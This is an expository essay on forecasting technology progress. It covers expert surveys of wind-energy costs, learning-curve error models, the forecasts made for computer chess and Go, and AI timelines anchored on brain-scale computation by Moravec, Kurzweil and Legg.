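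The typical wind expert underestimated how fast costs would fall. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* describes two international surveys of wind specialists, in 2015 and 2020, that asked about the lifetime cost per unit of electricity from a typical wind farm. Each expert gave a median forecast and a low-cost scenario, and thought there was only a 10% chance that costs would fall below the latter. Between 2014 and 2019, the cost fell by 28–36% for onshore wind and 28–49% for offshore wind. Both declines were steeper than in the typical expert's low-cost scenario.

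A trend model would have done no better for onshore wind. Over the long run, its cost had fallen by 10–20% with each doubling of capacity, but between 2014 and 2019 it fell by 35–46% per doubling. A trend model would probably have done worse for offshore wind, because its costs had risen between 2000 and 2014. The experts at least expected those costs to start falling, though they badly underestimated how fast.

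In the 2020 survey, experts forecast costs for 2050 that were about half of what the 2015 group had expected. Almost all of the revision came from the lower starting point. The experts expected about the same percentage decline as in 2015, which for onshore wind implied a fall of about 13% per doubling, close to the old long-run rate. So they accepted that costs were lower but treated the recent pace of decline as temporary. They may be right, since low interest rates and cheap steel contributed to the earlier decline, but those factors explain only a small part of the forecast error for onshore wind.

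Some expert forecasts of cost have been too low, so it would be a mistake to lower them all. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three, according to Farmer and Lafond.

### Better questions for experts

The 2015 wind survey showed experts a default estimate of the current cost, which they could change or keep. The organisers worried that this number might have biased the answers towards it, and in 2020 they required all respondents to supply their own estimate. They also found that the more accurate experts in 2015 had expected lower costs and given wider ranges.

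Another proposal is to alternate between two groups. Technical specialists make a forecast, people who know about public policy and technology adoption comment on what could speed the technology up or hold it back, and the specialists revise their forecast. This could help with wind power, where engineers may not have foreseen the pressure on prices from governments' switch from fixed payments to competitive auctions. The proposal's supporters have run a pilot study to help forecasters think about such outside factors, but being better informed does not necessarily make forecasters more accurate.

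Researchers can also ask experts to judge something easier than a future price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customisation customers need, and the researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for past technologies with similar ratings. The paper reports that when they checked the method against the actual costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors to collect heat), the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83–100%. This is encouraging, but the test covered only three established technologies, and a wide range is more likely to overlap the actual costs than a narrow one.

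### Cost forecasts since 2022

Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used probabilistic cost forecasts to compare three futures for the world's energy system. They concluded that a rapid move to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to use fossil fuels, even without counting the damage from climate change. The case for moving quickly is much stronger if Wright's law is causal, meaning that producing more of a technology lowers its cost, because a fast transition would then bring the savings sooner.

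*Clean technology cost projections* (2025), which compiles cost estimates for energy modellers, cites recent findings that many cost projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. The pattern that Meng and colleagues found in 2019 costs thus seems to have continued after the period they studied.

For newer technologies, forecasters have little past data from which to estimate a trend. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) examines electrolysers, whose two main types are alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM). If manufacturers built only the alkaline type from now on, a forecast that put both types on one learning curve would still show the cost of PEM electrolysers falling, while a forecast with a separate curve for each type would show it unchanged. The actual cost would probably be somewhere in between, because the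 two types share some knowledge but use different materials and factories.

Forecasters similarly have to decide whether experience in one country lowers costs in others. Chinese and Western manufacturers may not learn from each other, and experience installing electrolysers in one country may not help builders elsewhere. Atouife and Jenkins find that such choices can produce widely different cost forecasts even when forecasters agree on how much costs fall per doubling. Farmer and Lafond's error formula does not cover this uncertainty because it assumes that the forecaster is following the right curve.

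### From a falling price to a new ability

Solar forecasters have two advantages over someone forecasting when a machine will acquire a new ability. They have decades of data measured in a unit whose meaning doesn't change, the watt. They also don't have to estimate how far a trend must go before the predicted event happens. A forecast of the price in 2030 needs no such threshold, and a forecast of when solar will undercut coal can use the published price of coal, though that price may change. Someone forecasting when a machine will reason as well as a person has to estimate how much computation this takes before any machine has done it.

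An uncertain requirement adds a term to the error formula. If R is the standard deviation of the forecaster's estimate of the requirement, on a logarithmic scale, and that estimate is independent of the trend, the variance of the gap between the technology and the requirement becomes:

K² × (t + t²/m) + R²

In the solar forecast for 2030 with correlated shocks, the trend is uncertain by about 0.45 orders of magnitude. If a forecaster of some new ability had an equally good trend but was unsure of the requirement by two orders of magnitude, the requirement would account for about 95% of the total variance. More years of data would shrink the estimation error in the trend but would not reduce the uncertainty about the requirement. Two orders of magnitude is modest for AI forecasting, where the central values for two anchors in a single model can be 13 orders apart.

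An error in the requirement shifts the forecast date less when the trend is fast. Solar modules take about 23 years to get ten times cheaper, so a tenfold error in the requirement would shift a solar forecast by about 23 years. For a quantity that grows fourfold a year, the same error would shift the date by only 1.7 years. Fast trends can also be steadier relative to their speed. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of transistors fell about 39% a year. If shocks are independent, the typical error ten years ahead equals 1.7 years of progress for transistors and 5.4 years for solar. This may partly explain why the computing forecasts in *The Year 2000* did so well, and it gives some support to anchoring AI forecasts on computation, whose price has also fallen quickly. A fast trend does not help if it breaks, or if the ability being forecast depends on something other than computation.

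Sahal's problem also applies to AI forecasts. While developers increase the computation used in training at a steady rate, a measure of AI ability will fit a trend against computation about as well as a trend against time. Once that growth slows, the two trends give different dates, just as Wright's and Moore's laws do when growth in solar production slows, and forecasters cannot tell from the earlier data which trend to trust.

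Calibration is the hardest part to reproduce when forecasting how much computation a machine will need for a given ability. Farmer and Lafond could check their ranges against the later records of 53 technologies. An equivalent check would need many abilities for which someone had estimated the required computation before a machine succeeded. Few such cases exist, and computer chess is one of the best documented.

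## Computer chess and Go: forecasts based on search speed

For forty years before a computer became chess champion, people published predictions of when it would happen. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the best-known early forecast in a 1957 lecture to operations researchers. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts that they told the audience machines could already think, learn and create. One of their four predictions, reproduced in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, was that a computer would hold the world chess title within a decade, provided the rules let it compete. They cited recent developments and the speed of research.

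The lecture appeared in print in 1958 (Simon, 1998), so the forecast's deadline was 1967 or 1968. Simon and Newell had no trend to extend. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman et al., 1990) dates the first programs that could follow the rules of chess to 1958. Eight years later, the best program played like an average tournament player.

In 1968 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, told David Levy at a party that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy, then Scottish champion, offered to bet £500 that it would not. Beating Levy was an easier milestone than Simon and Newell's, since he was far weaker than the world champion. Levy still won the bet, beating the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto in 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

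Levy had no trend to work from either, and his longer-range forecasts were poor. In 1973 he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction (recorded in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*). The 1978 match against Chess 4.7 was much harder than he had expected, and that November he wrote in The Spectator that a program might be champion "within a decade or two".

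### Why faster machines played better

A chess program of this period looked ahead through the possible moves, gave each final position a score, and worked backwards to the move that led to the best outcome against good replies. Programmers call one move by one side a ply. A typical position has about 38 possible moves, so each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38. A technique called alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot affect the choice, which cuts the multiplier to about six.

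Chess ratings put people and machines on the same scale. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating gap / 400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points, counting a draw as half a point. Hsu and colleagues put an average tournament player's rating at about 1500.

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured the value of search depth by having two copies of his chess machine Belle play each other, identical except that one searched a ply deeper. In one match the three-ply version scored 4 out of 20 points against the four-ply version, which corresponds to a gap of about 240 rating points. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) gives the overall results of the two Belle experiments. The first, published in 1982, covered depths of three to eight plies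 in 100 games, and the average gain was 246 rating points per ply. The second, published in 1983, covered four to nine plies in 300 games, and the average gain was 217.

If each additional ply of search adds about 200 rating points and requires six times as much computation, a program gains about 77 points whenever its speed doubles. Computer speed was growing by a roughly constant percentage a year, so ratings should have risen by a roughly constant number of points a year. A forecaster could then work out when programs would reach the champion's rating.

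Thompson's matches were too short to establish the size of the gain. If one version takes 75% of the points in 20 games, Heinz's formula for the statistical error gives a 95% range of 56% to 94%, or about 40 to 480 rating points. Heinz estimated that a test for diminishing returns needed at least 1,000 games per match. He ran such a test with the commercial program Fritz 6 and found that the gain from searching one ply deeper fell from 159 points (five to six plies) to 84 (eleven to twelve). Thompson's second experiment had shown signs of the same decline, but most forecasters extrapolated in a straight line. Heinz published his result three years after a computer had beaten the world champion.

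### From Deep Thought to the champion

In 1990 the strongest chess machine was Deep Thought, which Hsu and other graduate students had built at Carnegie Mellon University. It searched 750,000 positions a second and was playing at a level of about 2600. Its builders, three of whom had moved to IBM, were planning a successor 1,000 times as fast. The expected gain was:

200 × log(1,000) / log(6) ≈ 770 points

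Hsu and colleagues rounded this up to 800 and forecast a rating of 3400, about 500 points above champion Garry Kasparov's record rating. They thought that, with other planned improvements, the machine could beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

By their figures, matching Kasparov required a rating of 2900. Deep Thought was 300 points short, and at 77 points per doubling of search speed it needed 3.9 doublings, or about 11 million positions a second. Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, used a lower gain of 40 points per doubling for ratings above 2500, based on Thompson's results. That raises the requirement to 7.5 doublings, or about 136 million positions a second. If speed doubled every year from mid-1990, Deep Thought would have matched Kasparov in 1994 by the first calculation and at the start of 1998 by the second.

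IBM's machine, by then called Deep Blue, played Kasparov twice. It lost 4–2 in February 1996, and in May 1997 it won by 3½ to 2½, as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* records. It searched up to about 100 million positions a second in the first match and 200 million in the second. The two rates of gain imply very different scores:

| Match | Points expected at 77 per doubling | Points expected at 40 per doubling | Deep Blue's actual points |
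|---|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | 4.8 of 6 | 2.8 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| May 1997 | 5.2 of 6 | 3.2 of 6 | 3.5 of 6 |

The lower rate fits much better. A machine as strong as the straight line implied should have scored about ten points in the twelve games, but Deep Blue scored five and a half, though twelve games is a small sample. The IBM team had also given Deep Blue a more detailed way of evaluating positions, so speed alone may have contributed even less than 40 points per doubling.

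The builders therefore made two errors. Their hardware arrived five years later than they had hoped and was a fifth as fast as planned, and each increase in speed improved play about half as much as they had assumed. The second error led them to underestimate the speed they needed by a factor of about twelve, but it moved the calculated date by less than four years because chess machines were getting faster so quickly.

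Robinson's figure was more cautious, but his hardware forecast was still too optimistic. He thought that a machine searching 3.75 billion positions a second, with a rating near 3000, was "not out of the question" by 1995. Deep Blue was still far slower than that in 1997. Robinson also warned that nobody knew how such an unbalanced player would fare against the best grandmasters.

### The dated forecasts

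In 1986, Levy extrapolated the ratings of the best programs from 1967 to 1985 by calendar year, without counting positions. Phelps and Whitley (1993), in the online discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, report that his line reached the world champion's rating in 1994. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later forecast human-level AI from similar trends, estimated how many moves ahead a champion-level machine would have to look and when special-purpose chess machines would be fast enough. By his own later account, the calculation in his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* gave 1998.

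Some forecasts came without a published calculation. Rocks's newspaper column *'Deep Thought' in chess* (February 1989) reported a prediction by Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion who worked on chess machines at Carnegie Mellon, that a successor to Deep Thought would be stronger than Kasparov within three years. Compute! (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery expected a computer champion within four years.

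Many others were sceptical. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes a 1984 panel of experts who could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human. Kasparov said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him. In *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), a published conference panel, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer argued that existing methods would be inadequate "for a long time to come". He thought it was easy to find positions that a program would misunderstand even if it ran 1,000 times faster.

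The largest poll took place at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, where organisers asked 43 computer scientists and strong players for a date. The median answer was about 2000, and the mean of those who gave a year was 2005. Hsu said 1994. Levy, whose own trend line had also given 1994, now said 2014. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, said 2000, but by 1993 he had moved his estimate to 2010–2020. His program could not evaluate whether an isolated pawn on its way to promotion was an asset or a burden, and he doubted that any feasible search would solve this problem.

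| Made | Forecaster | Basis | Forecast | Compared with May 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Pace of research | By 1967 | 30 years too early |
| 1986 | Levy | Ratings by year | 1994 | 3 years too early |
| 1989 | Berliner | No calculation given | By 1992 | 5 years too early |
| 1989 | Poll of 43 people | Judgement | About 2000 (median) | 3 years too late |
| 1989 | Levy, in the poll | Judgement | 2014 | 17 years too late |
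| 1989 | Kasparov | Judgement | Never | Wrong |
| 1990 | Adams | No calculation given | By 1994 | 3 years too early |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues | Search speed | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years too early |
| 1990 | Kurzweil | Search speed | 1998 | 1 year too late |
| 1991 | Schaeffer | Judgement | Not for "a long time" | Happened in 6 years |
| 1993 | Hyatt | Judgement | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years too late |

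The three forecasts based on a known trend were all within five years of the event, while individual judgements ranged from 1967 to never. But five years is a large error for a forecast made only two years ahead. Mullins's rule counts a forecast as successful if its error is within 30% of the forecast span. By that rule, Kurzweil succeeded, Levy's line narrowly failed, and Hsu and colleagues failed. The median of the 1989 poll also succeeded. Chess is therefore poor evidence that a trend beats a group of experts, especially since many of those experts knew the trend and presumably used it. It is better evidence against relying on a single expert. Levy, for example, changed his forecast from never to 1988–1998, then to 1994, and then to 2014.

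Thompson's case shows that a forecaster can correctly estimate what a technology requires and still get the date wrong. He recalled in 2005 that his rough calculations in the early 1980s had put world-class play at a search depth of 12 or 13 plies. Deep Blue searched about 12 plies in a typical three-minute move, with extra depth in critical lines. But at a tournament in the early 1980s, Thompson said that a program able to beat everyone was more than twenty years away. He could hardly have foreseen that IBM would pay for a machine with hundreds of special chess chips.

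The wording of the milestone also affects the scores. The poll asked when a program would be able to "defeat" the champion, without saying whether one game was enough. One participant in the 1993 discussion answered 1996 for a single game and 2020 for a match. The first answer was right, because Deep Blue won a game in 1996 in a match it lost. The second was 23 years too late. Winning a six-game match did not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player. *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess* (Levy, 1997) compared the result with trends in speed and yearly ratings and placed the machine only among the world's top four.

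The win followed decades of gradual improvement in chess programs. Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) shows machine ratings rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. AI Impacts found that the best programs on the Swedish rating list, which tests programs against each other on standard hardware, then kept improving at a fairly steady rate until 2018. *ROBOT* also uses chess to check an estimate of the brain's computing power.

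### Go and the change of method

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A typical position offers about 250 moves. At its best, alpha-beta pruning reduces the multiplier for each ply to about the square root of the number of moves, which is 16 for Go and 6 for chess. Searching 12 plies would then take about 130,000 times as much computation in Go as in chess. That difference is 17 doublings, so even at one doubling a year, Go programs would reach Deep Blue's depth 17 years after chess programs did.

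Searching deeper would also have helped less in Go than in chess. A chess program can roughly estimate who is winning by counting pieces. In Go, the value of a group of stones can depend on an unfinished fight on the other side of the board, and programmers had no quick way to score such a position. David Wilkins, another member of the 1991 panel, recommended Go as a better test for AI because he thought a successful program would need planning and goal-directed search, and would encourage machine learning.

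The forecasts reflected these difficulties. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who plays Go, told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or even longer for a computer to beat humans at the game. That year the computer scientist John Tromp, a strong amateur player, bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match by the end of 2010. Tromp won the bet, as Levy had won his, but lost to a program in 2012.

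In 2006 the French researcher Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, in which a Go program plays out many partly random games from a position and favours the moves that win most often. Programs using it did not need a hand-written rule for scoring positions. In March 2014 Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with four extra stones at the start, a large handicap. Two months later Coulom told *Wired* that beating a top player without a handicap might take another ten years, though he disliked making predictions.

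It took less than two. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017.

DeepMind kept the tree search in AlphaGo but used neural networks to guide it. Its researchers first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions. They improved it by having it play against versions of itself, and used positions from such games to train a second network to estimate who would win. During a game, AlphaGo used a move-prediction network to select moves to examine and the second network to evaluate the resulting positions. It considered thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

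DeepMind's published tests give an idea of how much the new method mattered. On a single machine, AlphaGo's rating was about 960 points above Crazy Stone's. Running AlphaGo on about 25 times as many processors added only another 250 points. The comparison is imperfect because the single machine had graphics processors, which Crazy Stone did not use. Still, at AlphaGo's rate of improvement, gaining 960 points from extra processors alone would have taken about 18 doublings.

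More computing power still contributed to AlphaGo, but much of it went into training the networks before any match. A forecaster who counted only the positions searched during a game would have missed the computing power used in training.

Both games had a scale for measuring human skill. Go players rank themselves by the number of extra stones a weaker player needs, so Coulom knew roughly how much his program had to improve, just as Hsu knew how far Deep Thought was from Kasparov. Knowing the required improvement removes one of the largest uncertainties in an anchored forecast, but it was not enough for Go, because the forecast relied on the rate of progress of a method that was about to be replaced. In chess, programmers kept the same basic design of fast search and a hand-built scoring rule from the 1970s until Deep Blue's win, and the trend stayed usable even though its slope declined.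 Nobody could be sure beforehand that the design would last. Schaeffer had good reasons in 1991 to think that chess would need a new method, and although it did not, a change of that kind later transformed Go.

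## Matching the brain's processing speed: Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

Chess programmers knew from ratings how far their machines had to improve, but no rating scale compares programs with a whole human mind. Some forecasters have therefore used the brain as the anchor, estimating how many operations it performs per second and working out when computers will match it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made one of the best-known estimates, and Kurzweil made a higher one. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, also relied on growth in computing power but did not set a fixed amount that would be required. All three gave dates in the 2020s, though for different events.

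### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is well understood and robot vision programs do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasons in three steps:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals edges or movement in one patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, so it makes 10^7 detections a second.
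2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre, matching all of it takes 10^14 instructions a second.

The second step assumes that an efficient program can get the retina's results without copying its cells. Moravec conceded that 10^14 instructions a second, or 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, was probably too few to simulate every neuron. He thought programs could instead imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

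The third step is the weakest. In a published exchange about the paper, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat, highly optimised and unusually regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He preferred to compare neuron counts, and put the brain's at 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina's, which would lower the estimate to between 10^12 and 10^13. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might be too small, but his own ratio implies that it is too large. He also made an estimate by counting the signals that pass between small columns of cells in the cortex, and got 10^16.

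Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, because evolution can use the same resources to build either one large neuron or two small ones. He accepted that the retina might do either more or less computing per cubic centimetre than the rest of the brain.

Even the ratio of volumes is doubtful. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. At a full square centimetre, the brain would be 30,000 times as large as the retina, rather than the 100,000 times he used. The human retina covers about ten square centimetres, which lowers the ratio to about 3,000 and the brain's total to about 3 × 10^12.

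The methods therefore give estimates from 10^12 to 10^16. Computer power was doubling every year when Moravec wrote, and at that pace it would grow by four orders of magnitude in about 13 years. That uncertainty is large but tolerable for a forecast three decades ahead.

Moravec offered chess as a check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. He calculated that Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two about equal. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The match result is also consistent with a brain running 10^13 instructions a second at an efficiency of about a third, or 10^16 at about one in 3,000. Better software has since reduced the computation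 needed for the same strength of play, so the comparison also depends on which chess program one chooses.

A second check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections stores one byte, the brain holds 10^14 bytes. Computers usually have about one byte of memory for each instruction they can run in a second, so a computer with that much memory would typically run about 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec acknowledged that computers have this ratio because it suits the people who use them.

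### How the requirement and the dates moved

The figure of 10^14 was Moravec's third estimate. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) traces the changes, and his 1988 book *Mind Children* gives the dates he published in the middle of the period.

| Made | Instructions per second | Method | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Switching operations in the brain | About ten years, with a project on the scale of the Apollo programme |
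| Late 1970s | 10^12 | As before | A supercomputer in about 20 years, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made |
| 1988 | 10^13 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010; a $1,000 computer by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | Retina, scaled up by volume | A supercomputer within about a decade; a $1,000 computer before 2030 |

Moravec's two early forecasts depended on somebody paying for the machine, and he changed them as that came to look unlikely. From 1988 he relied on falling prices instead. Ten years later, his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain was ten times higher, but he still expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2030, because new data showed prices falling faster than before.

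The date forecast in 1998 follows from the formula for the waiting time. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) puts the personal computers of 1997 at just over 100 million instructions a second, a millionth of the requirement. Closing that gap takes 20 doublings. If computers doubled in power every year, as they were doing then, they would meet the requirement in 2017. At the 18-month pace of the 1980s it would be 2027, and at the two-year pace of earlier decades 2037.

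None of these is a date for human-level AI. Moravec thought a supercomputer would be fast enough by about 2008, but that nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He thought intelligent machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Even then, he expected robots to improve in stages, with humanlike ones possible by the middle of the century.

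Moravec's date for the $10 million supercomputer was 2010, and his 1988 book put "human equivalence" 40 years away, in 2028. Later summaries often merge these dates. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists his 1988 forecast as 2010. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2010 and later revised the date to 2040. Most of the apparent thirty-year slip comes from comparing a date for hardware with a date for robots. Moravec encouraged the confusion at times, as in 1998, when he told a correspondent that he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020".

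### Kurzweil: hardware first, software a decade later

Kurzweil based his estimate on the connections between neurons. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. This gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, or 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a $1,000 device to match the brain by 2019, according to Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects AI forecasts. In 2001 he gave the date as 2023.

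Kurzweil offset the higher requirement by predicting that the growth rate of computing power would keep rising. He then allowed about another decade for software, which he expected brain research to help provide. He concluded that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation, in 2029. He has a public bet on that date with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and he repeated the forecast in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

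Critics have attacked both halves of the argument. The economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book when it came out and identified Moore's law as the key to the case for AI. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reprints the review. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, objected more to the other half of the argument. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* summarises his 2011 criticism as a disagreement over how fast brain science and AI were advancing.

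Kurzweil's reputation as a forecaster rests partly on his own claim that 86% of his predictions have come true. He counts 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", figures that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis has repeated. A stricter reviewer who checked the list Diamandis cited found 7% correct. The same reviewer objected that Kurzweil rounds up his evidence. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that the annual gain would exceed a year within a decade. The true figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Neither score helps much in judging his forecast for 2029, because both give equal weight to predictions on many subjects and neither is compared with a naive baseline.

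### Legg: hardware makes the search easier

In the blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years and extended the line to 10^18 FLOP per second by 2020. He did not say how many FLOP per second the brain performs. He thought computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More power would still help, because researchers could test more ideas and make do with less efficient ones.

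The date therefore depended on his judgement of the research. He thought neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards. He saw the cortex as the hard part, but guessed that within ten years machine-learning methods such as deep belief networks, an early type of deep neural network, would be powerful enough to play its role. He put the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI at 2025 and the mean of his probability distribution at 2028, with a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. Two years later he described the distribution as log-normal, which, given that peak and mean, puts the median at about 2027.

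Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, asked in the comments how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when people with similar knowledge disagreed. He named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as someone who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends gave similar dates, but admitted that his sample was probably biased.

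His date has barely moved since, but he now splits the milestone into minimal and full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* gives his definition of minimal AGI as AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. He told the mathematician Hannah Fry in an interview that the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 was 50%. That estimate fits the 2009 forecast well if "roughly human level" meant minimal AGI, but if it meant full AGI, his expected date has slipped by several years.

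### What the hardware did

The hardware forecasts can be scored now. Speeds below are in FLOP per second.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s: 10^12 in a supercomputer in about 20 years | ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories, in December 1996 |
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 for $10 million before 2010 | Virginia Tech's cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers, by early 2004, for about $6 million |
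| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 for $1,000 by 2030 | A $699 graphics card in 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 in a supercomputer by about 2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L in 2005, under a $290 million contract that also paid for a second machine |
| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 for $1,000 before 2030 | A $1,999 graphics card in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 by 2019 | About 10^13 from a $1,200 graphics card |
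| Legg, 2009: 10^18 in a supercomputer by 2020 | Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in 2022 |

Moravec's forecasts did very well. Even the one from the 1970s came true, in a weapons laboratory. After inflation, $1,999 in 2025 is about $1,000 in 1998 money. A millionfold gain between 1997 and 2025 means a doubling about every 17 months. That is close to the pace of the 1980s and slower than the yearly doubling Moravec saw when he wrote, but his forecast allowed for the slower pace.

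The price of a graphics card doesn't include the rest of the computer, and these cards reach their top speed only on work that splits into many identical steps. Moravec had general-purpose machines in mind. Dan Clemmensen, a computer engineer who took part in the 1998 exchange, suggested that more specialised hardware might get there sooner. Neural networks suit graphics chips, so the comparison is reasonable for present-day AI.

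Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 was more than a thousand times too high, and a card sold for $1,599 in late 2022 still had only about 1/240 of the processing speed he thought was needed to match the brain. If he had used Moravec's estimate of that speed, he would have been only a few years early.

The supercomputer that Legg predicted arrived two years late. He also expected one capable of about 10^20 operations per second before 2030. On the benchmark he used, the fastest machine was below 2 × 10^18 at the end of 2024. But AI developers use less precise arithmetic, and at that precision the 100,000 chips that xAI installed in Memphis in 2024 could already perform about 10^20.

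### Whether the abilities followed

Nothing like human-level AI appeared when Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 in 2005. Moravec had never expected it to, because he thought AI research would have to wait for cheap computers. He argued from the history of his field that the typical AI program had about a million instructions a second to work with between 1960 and 1990, because budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. Once that figure began doubling every year, robots soon went from struggling to cross a room to driving across the country.

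Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, raised two problems with this. First, if computing power sets the pace, funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Second, Moravec took his examples, such as chess and speech recognition, from fields that many researchers had avoided because they seemed to depend on computing power. Those researchers had instead chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew.

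Moravec answered the first point with a small model. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would get human-level AI in year 20, when their machines became fast enough. Ten researchers sharing the same budget would have fast enough machines in year 14, but could not do enough trial and error by then. Moravec replied to the second point that intelligence would need terabytes of knowledge as well as speed. Hanson pressed him on whether progress in acquiring that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware, and Moravec conceded only that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases.

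Language models have since shown that computing power can help with knowledge too, because it lets developers train them on enormous amounts of text. This supports Moravec's general view over that of his adviser, John McCarthy, who held that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. But the breakthrough came from neural networks, and in 1998 Moravec thought robots would do better with more specialised designs. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview, reports that he considers AI broadly on track, but that he had expected engineers to program advanced AI module by module and had not expected neural networks to be able to pass the Turing test so soon.

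He was also partly wrong about the order in which machines would gain abilities. In 1998 he compared computing to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic already under water, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction at the peaks. AI systems now do research mathematics, while robots still lack a person's all-round skill with their hands, as he expected. But machines became fluent in conversation long before they could reliably tidy a kitchen.

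At the end of 2011 Legg also made a shorter-range forecast, predicting an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. This would be a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could also solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 separate systems had learned most of these skills. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that handled text, images and a robot arm, followed in 2022. Legg's forecast was a few years early, a fairly small error for such a specific prediction.

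### Running a mind and training one

Moravec's 10^14 is an estimate of the speed a computer needs to do what an adult brain does from moment to moment. It leaves out the computation needed to produce the program the computer would run.

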